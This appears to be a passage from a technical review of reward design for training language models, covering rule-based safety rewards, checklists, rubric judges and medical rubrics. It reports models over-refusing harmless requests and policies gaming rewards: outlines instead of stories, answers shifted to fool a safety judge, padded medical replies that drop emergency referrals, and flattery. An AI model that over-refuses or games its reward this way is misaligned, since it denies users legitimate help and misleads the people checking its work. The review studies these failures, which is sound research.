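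To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker answers in each comparison for a harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model still refused too often, but it no longer refused everything.

Rule-based rewards avoid this failure because the judge checks the policy's new answers during training, so the policy loses reward whenever it refuses a harmless request. A judge that gave each new answer one overall score would have the same advantage. The failure is therefore better evidence against fixed comparison datasets than against holistic labels.

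Annotators can also add preferences that the developer didn't request. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers to people in distress that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. An overall rating doesn't show this preference. With rules, a developer can add a proposition about providing resources and mark it as undesirable, as Mu and colleagues did for soft refusals.

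### What 518 labelled answers leave out

The rules needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which is the strongest claim for their efficiency. The human-data version used about fifty times as many, with four rated answers for each of about 6,700 prompts (roughly 27,000 in total).

Counted in verdicts, the gap is much smaller. The researchers marked each of the 518 answers for the truth of each proposition. If they judged all 21 every time, that comes to nearly 10,900 verdicts, or about two fifths of the number of ratings. They were also experts on the policy, whose time presumably costs more than an annotator's. (The paper gives no labour times for either method.)

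The researchers used the 518 answers to test the judge's instructions, and did not train the reward model on them either. They read the judge's mistakes and rewrote the prompt for each proposition, often several times. They also needed a detailed policy, a moderation model to find relevant prompts, and a model willing to write disallowed content. Human annotation takes extra work too, since annotators need written instructions and the team audited samples of their work every week. But a correction to a judge's prompt applies to all the data at once, whereas a mistake in the annotators' instructions can mean collecting the labels again.

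The reward also takes more judge calls than a trained reward model, which scores an answer in one pass. It uses between 13 and 18 propositions per answer, depending on the type of request, and each proposition has its own prompt.

Mu and colleagues also trained a version on human data cut down to 518 answers. It did worse than the full human data on both measures in the table, and its F1 was lower than with no safety training. They call the comparison only a ballpark estimate, because different people labelled the two sets. The comparison also favours the judge, which could already recognise an apology or a threat and needed only its instructions adjusted, while the reward model had to learn when a refusal is appropriate from 518 ratings. The run shows that human labels are more useful for tuning a capable judge than for training a reward model, but that would probably hold for holistic judgments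 as well.

### The judge has to be good

Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes on the labelled answers. Average accuracy was 44, 68, 75 and 94 per cent, from the smallest judge to the largest, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The largest judge was comparable in size to GPT-4.

The averages need to be read with care. On whether an answer contained disallowed content, the smallest judge was right 7.4 per cent of the time and the next one 92.5 per cent. These figures add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests that the smallest judge nearly always answered yes and the next one nearly always no. If so, a judge could score about 92.5 per cent by always answering no, and the largest judge's 96.9 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The largest judge was weakest (82.9 per cent) on whether an answer fully complied with the request, the proposition closest to an overall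 judgment of quality.

The trained model was about equally safe with all four judges, but it refused needlessly more often when the judge was smaller. This happened because smaller judges led the reward to rank a worse answer above the ideal one more often, especially when the model should have helped. With the smallest judge, the reward made this error in 33 per cent of comparisons when the model should have helped and 5 per cent when it should have refused. With the largest judge, the figures were 1.5 and 0.3 per cent. Those may be slightly too low, because the researchers had used the same rules to filter the synthetic answers.

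Even a good judge becomes less reliable once a policy trains against it. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a policy whose harmful answers shifted toward ones that a safety judge confidently rated as safe. Adding another judge may not help much. People identified ten such answers, and none of the other language models tested caught more than one.

### Later practice at the laboratories

Developers have kept written criteria in their safety rewards, but not always in such fine detail. OpenAI itself moved to something coarser for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward with two parts, each between 0 and 1. One is a safety score $s$ that reflects how badly an answer violates the written policy, and the other is a helpfulness score $h$. The reward is their product:

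$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy earns 0, however helpful it is. A refusal that suggests a useful alternative might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earn 0.5. With a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the violation. The same problem arises with medical rubrics.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with training that rewards correct refusals, keeping everything else the same. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. The experiment tests which behaviour to reward, so it can't show whether two scores are better than 21 propositions, but two were evidently enough for a good balance of safety and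 helpfulness.

Other companies mix the two kinds of label. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a reward that combines a model of human preferences with a critic that grades answers against set rubrics. NVIDIA still used comparison data for the safety training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), but designed the pairs for safe prompts so that the rejected answer is a needless refusal. OpenAI's first dataset had lacked such examples.

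Rewarding safety alone reliably makes models refuse too often. In its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team reports that a reward from a safety classifier made a small model almost perfectly safe by causing it to refuse extremely often. A reward that also penalised refusals still raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) comes closer to a comparison with holistic labels. It reports that separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts gave a better balance than a single preference reward for both.

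However, penalizing a model for refusing harmless requests does not guarantee that it will keep complying with them. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models, used a judge that fails an answer for refusing a harmless request or for helping with a harmful one. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent during reinforcement learning, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent, both in relative terms. The mix of training prompts may be part of the reason. It included five harmful requests for every harmless one, and Mu and colleagues also found that the mix affects this balance. A later training stage restored nearly all of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals.

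User ratings can also work against a written policy. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the company's published specification discourages. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are holistic labels, and users evidently gave some thumbs-up for flattery.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to turn a policy into criteria. It used a model to convert the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria, including overstated certainty and excessively harsh feedback. AI feedback sets the initial weights, and a developer can then change selected ones. This gives developers far more controls than Mu and colleagues' 21 propositions, but neither paper establishes that a developer can change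 one behaviour without affecting the others. Mu and colleagues did test hand-set weights for their five classes of answer. Multiplying all of those weights by ten raised the share of refusals in ideal style from 2.9 to 67.5 per cent and hardly changed F1 (93.1 and 92.9). In *SAVeR²* (2026), however, giving one part of a safety reward four times the weight of the others made training unstable and lowered the final scores.

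## Checklists against reward models on open-ended requests

A safety policy applies the same rules to every request, so a company can write its criteria once. But most requests also have requirements of their own, such as that a translation be in Spanish or a cover letter be about 200 words. Nobody can list these in advance for every user, so researchers have language models write criteria for each request.

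### Writing and scoring a checklist

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, using checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the checklists and judged the answers, so the method needed no new human labels.

The simplest way to make a checklist is to ask a model to turn the request into yes-or-no questions. The researchers got better checklists by having four smaller models answer the request, then asking a larger model to list every way such answers could fail. The larger model also rated each question's importance from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 requests, they preferred the failure-based one 56 per cent of the time and the direct one 38 per cent. The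 biggest difference was in how many questions tested only one thing (90 per cent against 68).

The 7-billion-parameter model then writes two answers to each request. The judge scores each answer 25 times on every checklist question, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the 25 scores. Language models are bad at counting letters or commas, so when code can check a requirement exactly, the large model also writes a short program for it. The program gives 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the method averages that with the judge's score.

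Each answer's total is a weighted average over the questions, and the answer with the higher total becomes the winner of a training pair. The researchers kept the 40 per cent of pairs with the largest gap on any one question and trained on them with direct preference optimisation. The policy therefore learns from a holistic label rather than from the separate verdicts, which only help determine which answer wins and which pairs are kept.

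One request in the paper was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The policy produced a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both answers 100. When it had to say whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave them 95.2 and 0. (The program for this request passed both answers, which shows why it helps to average in the judge's score.)

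### Results on five benchmarks

The researchers compared checklists with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork is the better stand-in for holistic labels because ArmoRM already uses attribute ratings. They also tested the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, again averaging 25 scores per answer.

IFEval tests format instructions that a program can check. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet the requirements in more open-ended requests. The FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet every requirement. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's.

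| Source of the training pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

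(The IFEval column averages four scores. The paper prints 76.0 for Skywork, but its four scores average 76.4.)

Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The paper's title still overstates their advantage, because Skywork did better on both benchmarks of general quality. On AlpacaEval, Skywork led checklists by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after correcting for answer length. ArmoRM also beat checklists on the corrected score.

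The three benchmarks on which checklists did better than reward models all grade answers against explicit requirements, which is what the checklists trained the model to meet. Such benchmarks are the most favourable test for finer labels, as was Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment. Even so, the gain on IFEval was uneven. On its strictest score, the checklist-trained model improved only from 72.5 to 72.6, although the model trained with Skywork's reward model fell to 68.0.

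Checklists were also worse than Skywork at predicting which answer people prefer. On RewardBench, they picked the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time for difficult chat, compared with Skywork's 89.9 per cent, and 71.4 per cent of the time for safety, compared with Skywork's 93.0 per cent. NVIDIA's researchers had also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a chatbot.

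### The criteria or the judge

The checklist judge's size alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, though it is much larger than either reward model (Skywork has 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM has 8 billion). Training on a single overall score from the same judge, without checklists, made the model worse on all five benchmarks (only slightly on Arena-Hard) and left it behind the model trained with Skywork on four.

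Some of the improvement over the plain judge came from the programs. On FollowBench, the plain judge scored 70.3, checklists without programs scored 73.8, and the full method scored 75.3. The best estimate of what the questions themselves added on that benchmark is therefore 3.5 points.

Some of the gain could also come from extra judging, since the full method scores every checklist question 25 times. Viswanathan and colleagues found that five scores per question worked about as well as 25 on IFEval and InFoBench. At that rate, a five-question checklist needs 25 scores, the same number the plain judge used, so extra judging probably explains little of the gain on those two benchmarks. On FollowBench, fewer scores gave less consistent improvements.

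The choice of questions mattered too. Checklists written directly from the request raised FollowBench only to 72.8 and slightly lowered most of the IFEval scores. In another version, the judge rated every answer on four fixed qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. This version scored lower than checklists on IFEval (74.6) and InFoBench (80.0) but slightly higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval (38.7 against 37.1). Criteria that fit the request seem to matter more for following detailed instructions than for general appeal.

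With 25 scores per question, judging took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took about three. Reducing this to five scores per question cut judging to 40 hours. A reward model such as Skywork processes each answer only once.

In early experiments, the policy also sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An outline of a story, for example, can mention every required element without being a story. The researchers then gave every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the answer address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. This requirement tests several qualities at once, which breaks the paper's rule that each question should test a single thing. It is close to a small holistic judgment, and it addresses a problem that none of the specific questions would have caught.

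### Bad criteria are worse than none

The difference between the two ways of writing checklists suggests that generated criteria vary in quality. To measure how much this matters, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two 8-billion-parameter judges on 5,000 preference pairs, then gave them rubrics written by the untrained versions of the same models. They tested the judges on pairs from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

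Most rubrics hardly changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. For the weaker judge, built on Tulu 3, the rubrics that did have an effect were more often harmful than helpful. The researchers then had GPT-5 grade five rubrics for each pair, and selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
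| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A bad rubric lowered each judge's accuracy by more than 10 points. The size of this effect may be inflated, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, and a rubric that does this will naturally help a judge pick the right answer. But the table shows that the judges were following the rubrics, including the bad ones.

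C2 trains one model to write better rubrics and another to ignore poor ones, with nothing but holistic preference labels. It measures the effect of a rubric by the judge's margin:

$$m = \log p(\text{preferred answer}) - \log p(\text{rejected answer})$$

Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 without a rubric, a margin of −0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.6, a margin of +0.41, counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 counts as misleading. A rubric that raises it only to 0.45 doesn't count as helpful, because the judge still picks the wrong answer. The method samples 16 rubrics per pair and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics. The judge learns to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading, and if it classifies one as misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

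C2 raised the Qwen3 judge's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 74.7 to 78.5 per cent and the Tulu 3 judge's from 55.0 to 58.3. It uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment, but it stayed around two points ahead of an ordinary judge that used the same amount of text on repeated votes. Removing the misleading rubrics from training hurt performance more than removing either the trained rubric writer or the judge's ability to reject rubrics.

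According to the abstract, C2 also lets an 8-billion-parameter judge match the performance it gets with rubrics from a model four times larger. That holds for Qwen3 but not for Tulu 3, which reached 70.4 per cent with the larger model's rubrics and 58.3 with C2. The rubric writer sees both answers, so part of the benefit of a stronger model's rubrics may come from questions that reveal which answer it rates higher, rather than from the criteria themselves.

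The improvement carried over to policy training. Kawabata and Sugawara used each judge to label 20,000 pairs of answers, then trained that judge's base model on the labels. On AlpacaEval with the length correction, the Tulu 3 policy scored 25.0 when trained on C2's labels and 19.0 when trained on the ordinary judge's labels. The Qwen3 policy scored 40.9 and 38.2, respectively. Both judges had started from the same preference labels, so the gain came from better use of holistic data rather than finer human labels.

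### Rubrics and scalar rewards from the same base model

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a rubric-guided judge with an ordinary reward model of the same size, which none of the experiments above did. Its system, OpenRS, gives an untrained language model a written guide to choosing criteria. For each pair of answers, the model describes how they differ, writes weighted criteria relevant to those differences, and scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The weighted average of these scores decides the winner.

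With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the natural opponent is a Skywork reward model that also started from Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs:

| | Skywork reward model | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| PPE Preference, Chinese part | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |

OpenRS averages 82.6 and the reward model 77.6, but each scores higher on two benchmarks. The rubrics helped most on tests where an attractive style or a plausible argument makes the better answer hard to identify. The reward model did better on PPE, which comes closest to measuring what ordinary users prefer.

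The comparison uses the same base model for both methods but not the same amount of computation at test time. OpenRS reasons in writing about every pair, in both orders, while the reward model only outputs a number. The comparison also doesn't test Qwen3-8B reasoning about the pairs without any criteria, so some of OpenRS's lead may come from the reasoning alone. OpenRS's guide also relied on human labels, because an automated search had refined it using about 2,000 labelled preferences. With a 235-billion-parameter judge, that search raised the guide's score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7.

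Jia and colleagues also trained a large in-house chatbot several times, changing only the source of reward. The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a scalar reward model and 71.3 with OpenRS. Over 70 per cent of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Scores on the other four rose by about one point on average, although the EQ-Bench score fell by a point. The judge was the 235-billion-parameter model, so its size may account for some of the difference. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45 per cent of the time in each training step.

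A smaller judge can do well if it has trained for the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present Rubric-ARM, in which one 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric and another uses it to compare two answers. After a warm-up on synthetic rubrics, the two train in turns. Both earn reward when the final choice matches the preference label, so the rubric writer learns from the labels which criteria predict people's choices. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 per cent accuracy over ten measures, compared with 58.9 for the same base model prompted to write rubrics and judge with them without this training.

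Xu and colleagues then trained the same chatbot that Viswanathan and colleagues had used:

| Source of the training pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 |

Rubric-ARM beat Skywork on every benchmark here, including the two that Skywork had won against the checklists, and its two models combined are smaller than Skywork's single model. This is the best evidence so far that rubrics can compete with reward models on general quality as well as on explicit requirements. The comparison is not fully controlled, though, because Xu and colleagues copied the Skywork and checklist figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the training. Rubric-ARM's lead on AlpacaEval also shrinks to one point after the length correction.

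The same paper tests what a rubric adds to a fixed judge by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge pairs of answers with and without a rubric written by GPT-4.1 mini. The rubric raised average accuracy from 64.9 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy rose from 13.2 to 42.5 per cent on precise instructions but fell from 89.6 to 79.6 per cent on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions. A rubric helps the judge check requirements it would otherwise miss, but apparently also leads it to overlook things it would have caught without one.

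### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well may still give a poor signal late in training, when most of the policy's answers are good. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward model's errors in scoring the best answers cause most of the damage when a policy over-optimises a reward.

Their argument starts from the ordinary objective of RLHF, where $\beta$ is the price of drifting from the starting model. The ideal trained policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Let the reward be the answer's rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If an answer that the reward model places at rank $u$ has a true rank of $q(u)$, the average true rank after training is

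$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The exponential gives far more weight to answers near the top. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tenth of answers that the reward model likes best make up 63 per cent of what the policy writes after training, and the bottom tenth make up less than 0.01 per cent. The table applies the formula to reward models that are correct except that they rank one tenth of the answers backwards:

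| $\beta$ | No errors | Top tenth backwards | Bottom tenth backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| 0.03 | 0.970 | 0.924 | 0.970 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.995 |

The reward model's errors in ranking the worst answers are harmless, but its errors among the best answers matter more as $\beta$ falls and the policy follows the reward more closely. The policy's reward score keeps rising, while its true quality peaks at about 0.92 and then falls towards 0.90, because the answer the reward model scores highest is the worst of the top tenth by true quality.

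The theorem assumes that errors depend only on how good an answer is. Real reward models also make errors that depend on length or formatting, which can affect answers of any quality. But even without the full theorem, mistakes about the answers a reward model rates highest matter most, because training moves the policy towards those answers.

Labels on excellent answers are hard to collect because the starting model rarely writes such answers. A stronger model can supply them, but a reward model trained on its answers may learn to recognise that model's style. Zhang and colleagues expect rubrics to avoid this, because a criterion such as whether an answer identifies a medical emergency doesn't depend on style. However, two answers may meet every criterion in a rubric and tie. The researchers therefore show GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, ask it to add criteria that separate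 them, and repeat with the new top two.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics made in different ways. When the rubrics came from the prompt alone, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the finished Qwen3-8B chatbot 31.3 per cent of the time on general requests. Refining each rubric on one pair of good answers raised this to 33.5 per cent, one pair of excellent answers to 36.8, and four varied pairs of excellent answers to 39.7. The gain was larger in finance, from 37.2 to 49.6 per cent.

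GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers chose this so that differences between the rubric writer's and judge's preferences couldn't affect the comparison, but it probably makes the measured gains larger than they would be with another judge. The results compare rubrics with each other and don't include a reward model trained on the same excellent answers. They therefore support the claim that a rubric should distinguish among the best answers, but only indirectly support the claim that rubrics do this better than holistic labels.

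### One criterion at a time

The judges in most of these experiments were larger or better trained than the policy. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, however, Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. They relied on the fact that a model can often recognise the better of two stories even when it can't write one as good.

For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on one criterion, and a story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. If a story wins five of its seven comparisons on plot, its reward is 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the policy can't raise it by learning to satisfy a lenient judge.

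Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. At step 350, for example, narrative tension counts for one half, and prompt, plot and character count for one sixth each.

The researchers trained models on single criteria before choosing 100 steps. Each model kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined, which shows that a fine-grained reward can do harm when used alone for too long.

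According to an appendix, if two stories differ in quality by $|\Delta|$ and the judge picks the better one with probability $q$, choosing the judge's favourite improves on a random choice by $|\Delta|(q - \tfrac12)$ on average. For a difference of 0.2 and a judge that is right 75 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.05. Training stops improving the stories if they become too alike or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and it makes them worse if the policy finds flaws that make the judge more likely to pick a story. When the researchers trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the variety of the model's word choices fell by 27 per cent, compared with 7 per cent with their own method. The model also repeated phrases more, and some stories contained stray text that wasn't English.

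On FictionBench, a set of story prompts judged by GPT-5.2, the finished model beat the starting model in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, while the version trained with the fixed rubric won 57.5 per cent. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the finished model's story 70.5 per cent of the time, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.55). They compared it only with the starting model, so their preferences confirm that the training worked but don't show that it worked better than training with the fixed rubric.

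### Comparing or adding criteria gradually

The ablations separate the two ideas. These are win rates on FictionBench:

| | Absolute scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from pairwise comparison, which added 12.1 points with the fixed rubric and 18.2 with the gradual one. Adding criteria gradually gained 4.3 points with comparisons but lost 1.8 with absolute scores. Each figure is based on 40 pairs of stories that GPT-5.2 judged seven times each, so differences of a few points could be noise. On a second story benchmark, the gradual version won 69.3 per cent and the fixed pairwise version won 68.2 per cent.

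In other runs, the researchers shuffled the order of the criteria, and the win rate on the second benchmark ranged from 51.4 to 72.1 per cent. That range is much wider than the difference in win rate between fixed and gradual criteria, so the experiments don't establish that the curriculum improves stories, though it may help to preserve variety.

The fixed-rubric method gives the judge all the criteria at once and asks for one overall verdict. The right-hand column of the table therefore also roughly compares a rubric-informed holistic verdict with separate verdicts on the same criteria. The separate verdicts had little or no advantage on overall quality. This fits the earlier calculation, in which criterion labels were much more informative than holistic labels about a single criterion but equally informative about the total.

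The pattern reversed on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The fixed rubric with absolute scores improved the starting model by 8.3 per cent. Gradually adding criteria raised the improvement to 13.4 per cent, and also switching to comparisons raised it only to 14.6 per cent. On the part of the benchmark where several doctors had approved each criterion, the three improvements were 7.5, 23.9 and 25.4 per cent.

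Motwani and colleagues argue that health criteria are easier to check than story criteria, so absolute scores for health are already fairly consistent and comparisons add little.

### The price of comparing

Scoring $k$ answers takes $k$ judgments per criterion, while comparing every pair takes $k(k-1)/2$. The eight stories in each group need 8 scores or 28 comparisons, and 16 answers would need 16 scores or 120 comparisons.

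The number of comparisons also grows with the number of criteria. Once all 13 are active, each prompt needs 364 comparisons, and the average over the whole run is 196. Giving each story one overall score would take 8 judgments per prompt. The winning method therefore used about 25 times as many judgments as the fixed rubric with absolute scores. More training steps would probably not have helped that baseline, which levelled off after a few hundred, but nobody tested whether it would have improved if the judge had scored each story 25 times and averaged the results. The small judge kept runs to between one and three days.

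Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments, in which the number of comparisons for $k$ answers grows roughly as $k \log_2 k$. That would save few comparisons for eight answers (24 instead of 28) but many for 64 (384 instead of 2,016). In training, OpenRS picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others only with that one, which takes just 7 comparisons for a group of eight.

The scheme with fewer comparisons gives a rougher reward, because each answer's score depends on a comparison with only one other answer. Even so, the chatbot Jia and colleagues trained this way averaged 71.3 on the five benchmarks, against 69.4 when the judge scored each answer separately under the same guide. Comparing answers seems to keep at least part of its advantage even when the judge doesn't compare every pair.

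## Adding up criteria in medical rubrics

Most developers turn a judge's verdicts on a rubric into a reward by adding up the points. In medicine, this can give a high reward to a dangerous answer, such as one that meets 29 of 30 criteria but fails to tell the user to go to hospital.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Early results with medical rubrics were encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

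They tried two aggregations. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict $c_j$ on each criterion (1 if the answer meets it, 0 if not), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so the reward is a holistic label informed by the criteria.

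For one question in the dataset, the weighted sum can score an overdose above the recommended dose. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data, explains what his readings mean and recommends all 780 would earn 2.0 of the 5.3 available points, while one that only recommends 150 would earn 1.9.

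Even so, training against rubrics worked better than training against a plain overall rating. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using physician-written criteria. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and every rubric in the table uses implicit aggregation.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating by a judge with the reference answer | 31.7 |
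| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

The best rubric added 12 points to the plain rating, but showing the judge the reference answer added 7.8 by itself. Turning that answer into criteria therefore added about 4 more. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly beat the rating with a reference answer, but the gap was only 0.3 points.

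In the main experiment, implicit aggregation scored up to a relative 31 per cent higher than the plain rating. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be brittle. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2. They suspect that language models are bad at writing pitfall criteria because this requires foreseeing how answers will go wrong.

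HealthBench also adds up points for separate criteria, so it is a favourable test for models trained on rubrics. But the models also improved on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 per cent in relative terms.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether a better rubric score means better medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of verdicts on separate criteria, then graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the usual score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These include whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in a long answer.

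Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The same thing happened in all three training runs and with a model twice the size. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that message.

A rubric from the training data shows how a model can lose the important advice and still gain reward. The user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Repeating that the pain began after the accident earns 8 points, and naming whiplash as a common injury earns 7. Suppose that urging the user to seek emergency care is worth 10, and that two answers earn 150 points each on everything else:

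| | Answer with the referral | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 10 | 0 |
| Repeats that the pain followed the accident | 0 | 8 |
| Names whiplash | 0 | 7 |
| Other criteria | 150 | 150 |
| Reward | 160/233 = 0.69 | 165/233 = 0.71 |

A policy needs some medical judgment to make emergency referrals appropriately, but almost none to repeat what the user has just written, so training favours the points that are easier to earn.

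The researchers saw this incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all, because no criterion penalized that.

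### Changing only the aggregation

The most informative experiments keep the wording of every criterion and change how the verdicts become a reward. The table also includes two controls that keep the weighted sum and change something else:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
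| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |

The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of that loss (8.9 points), and using one overall score recovered nearly 40 per cent (10.7 points). Both also improved coverage.

Length alone doesn't explain the loss. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, but making its answers 42 per cent shorter recovered only 1.1 points. Better weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests. (They set these weights by rule. Nobody tried fitting them to ranked answers, as Mu and colleagues did for safety.)

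The paper's own remedy, ProRubric, builds on the grouping. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and let $I_k$ be the set of criteria in group $k$. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group, so the answer gets either all of the group's points or none. ProRubric divides the car-accident rubric into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that omits the referral now loses all 59 points for the emergency group. Naming whiplash earns nothing unless the answer also covers everything else under possible causes.

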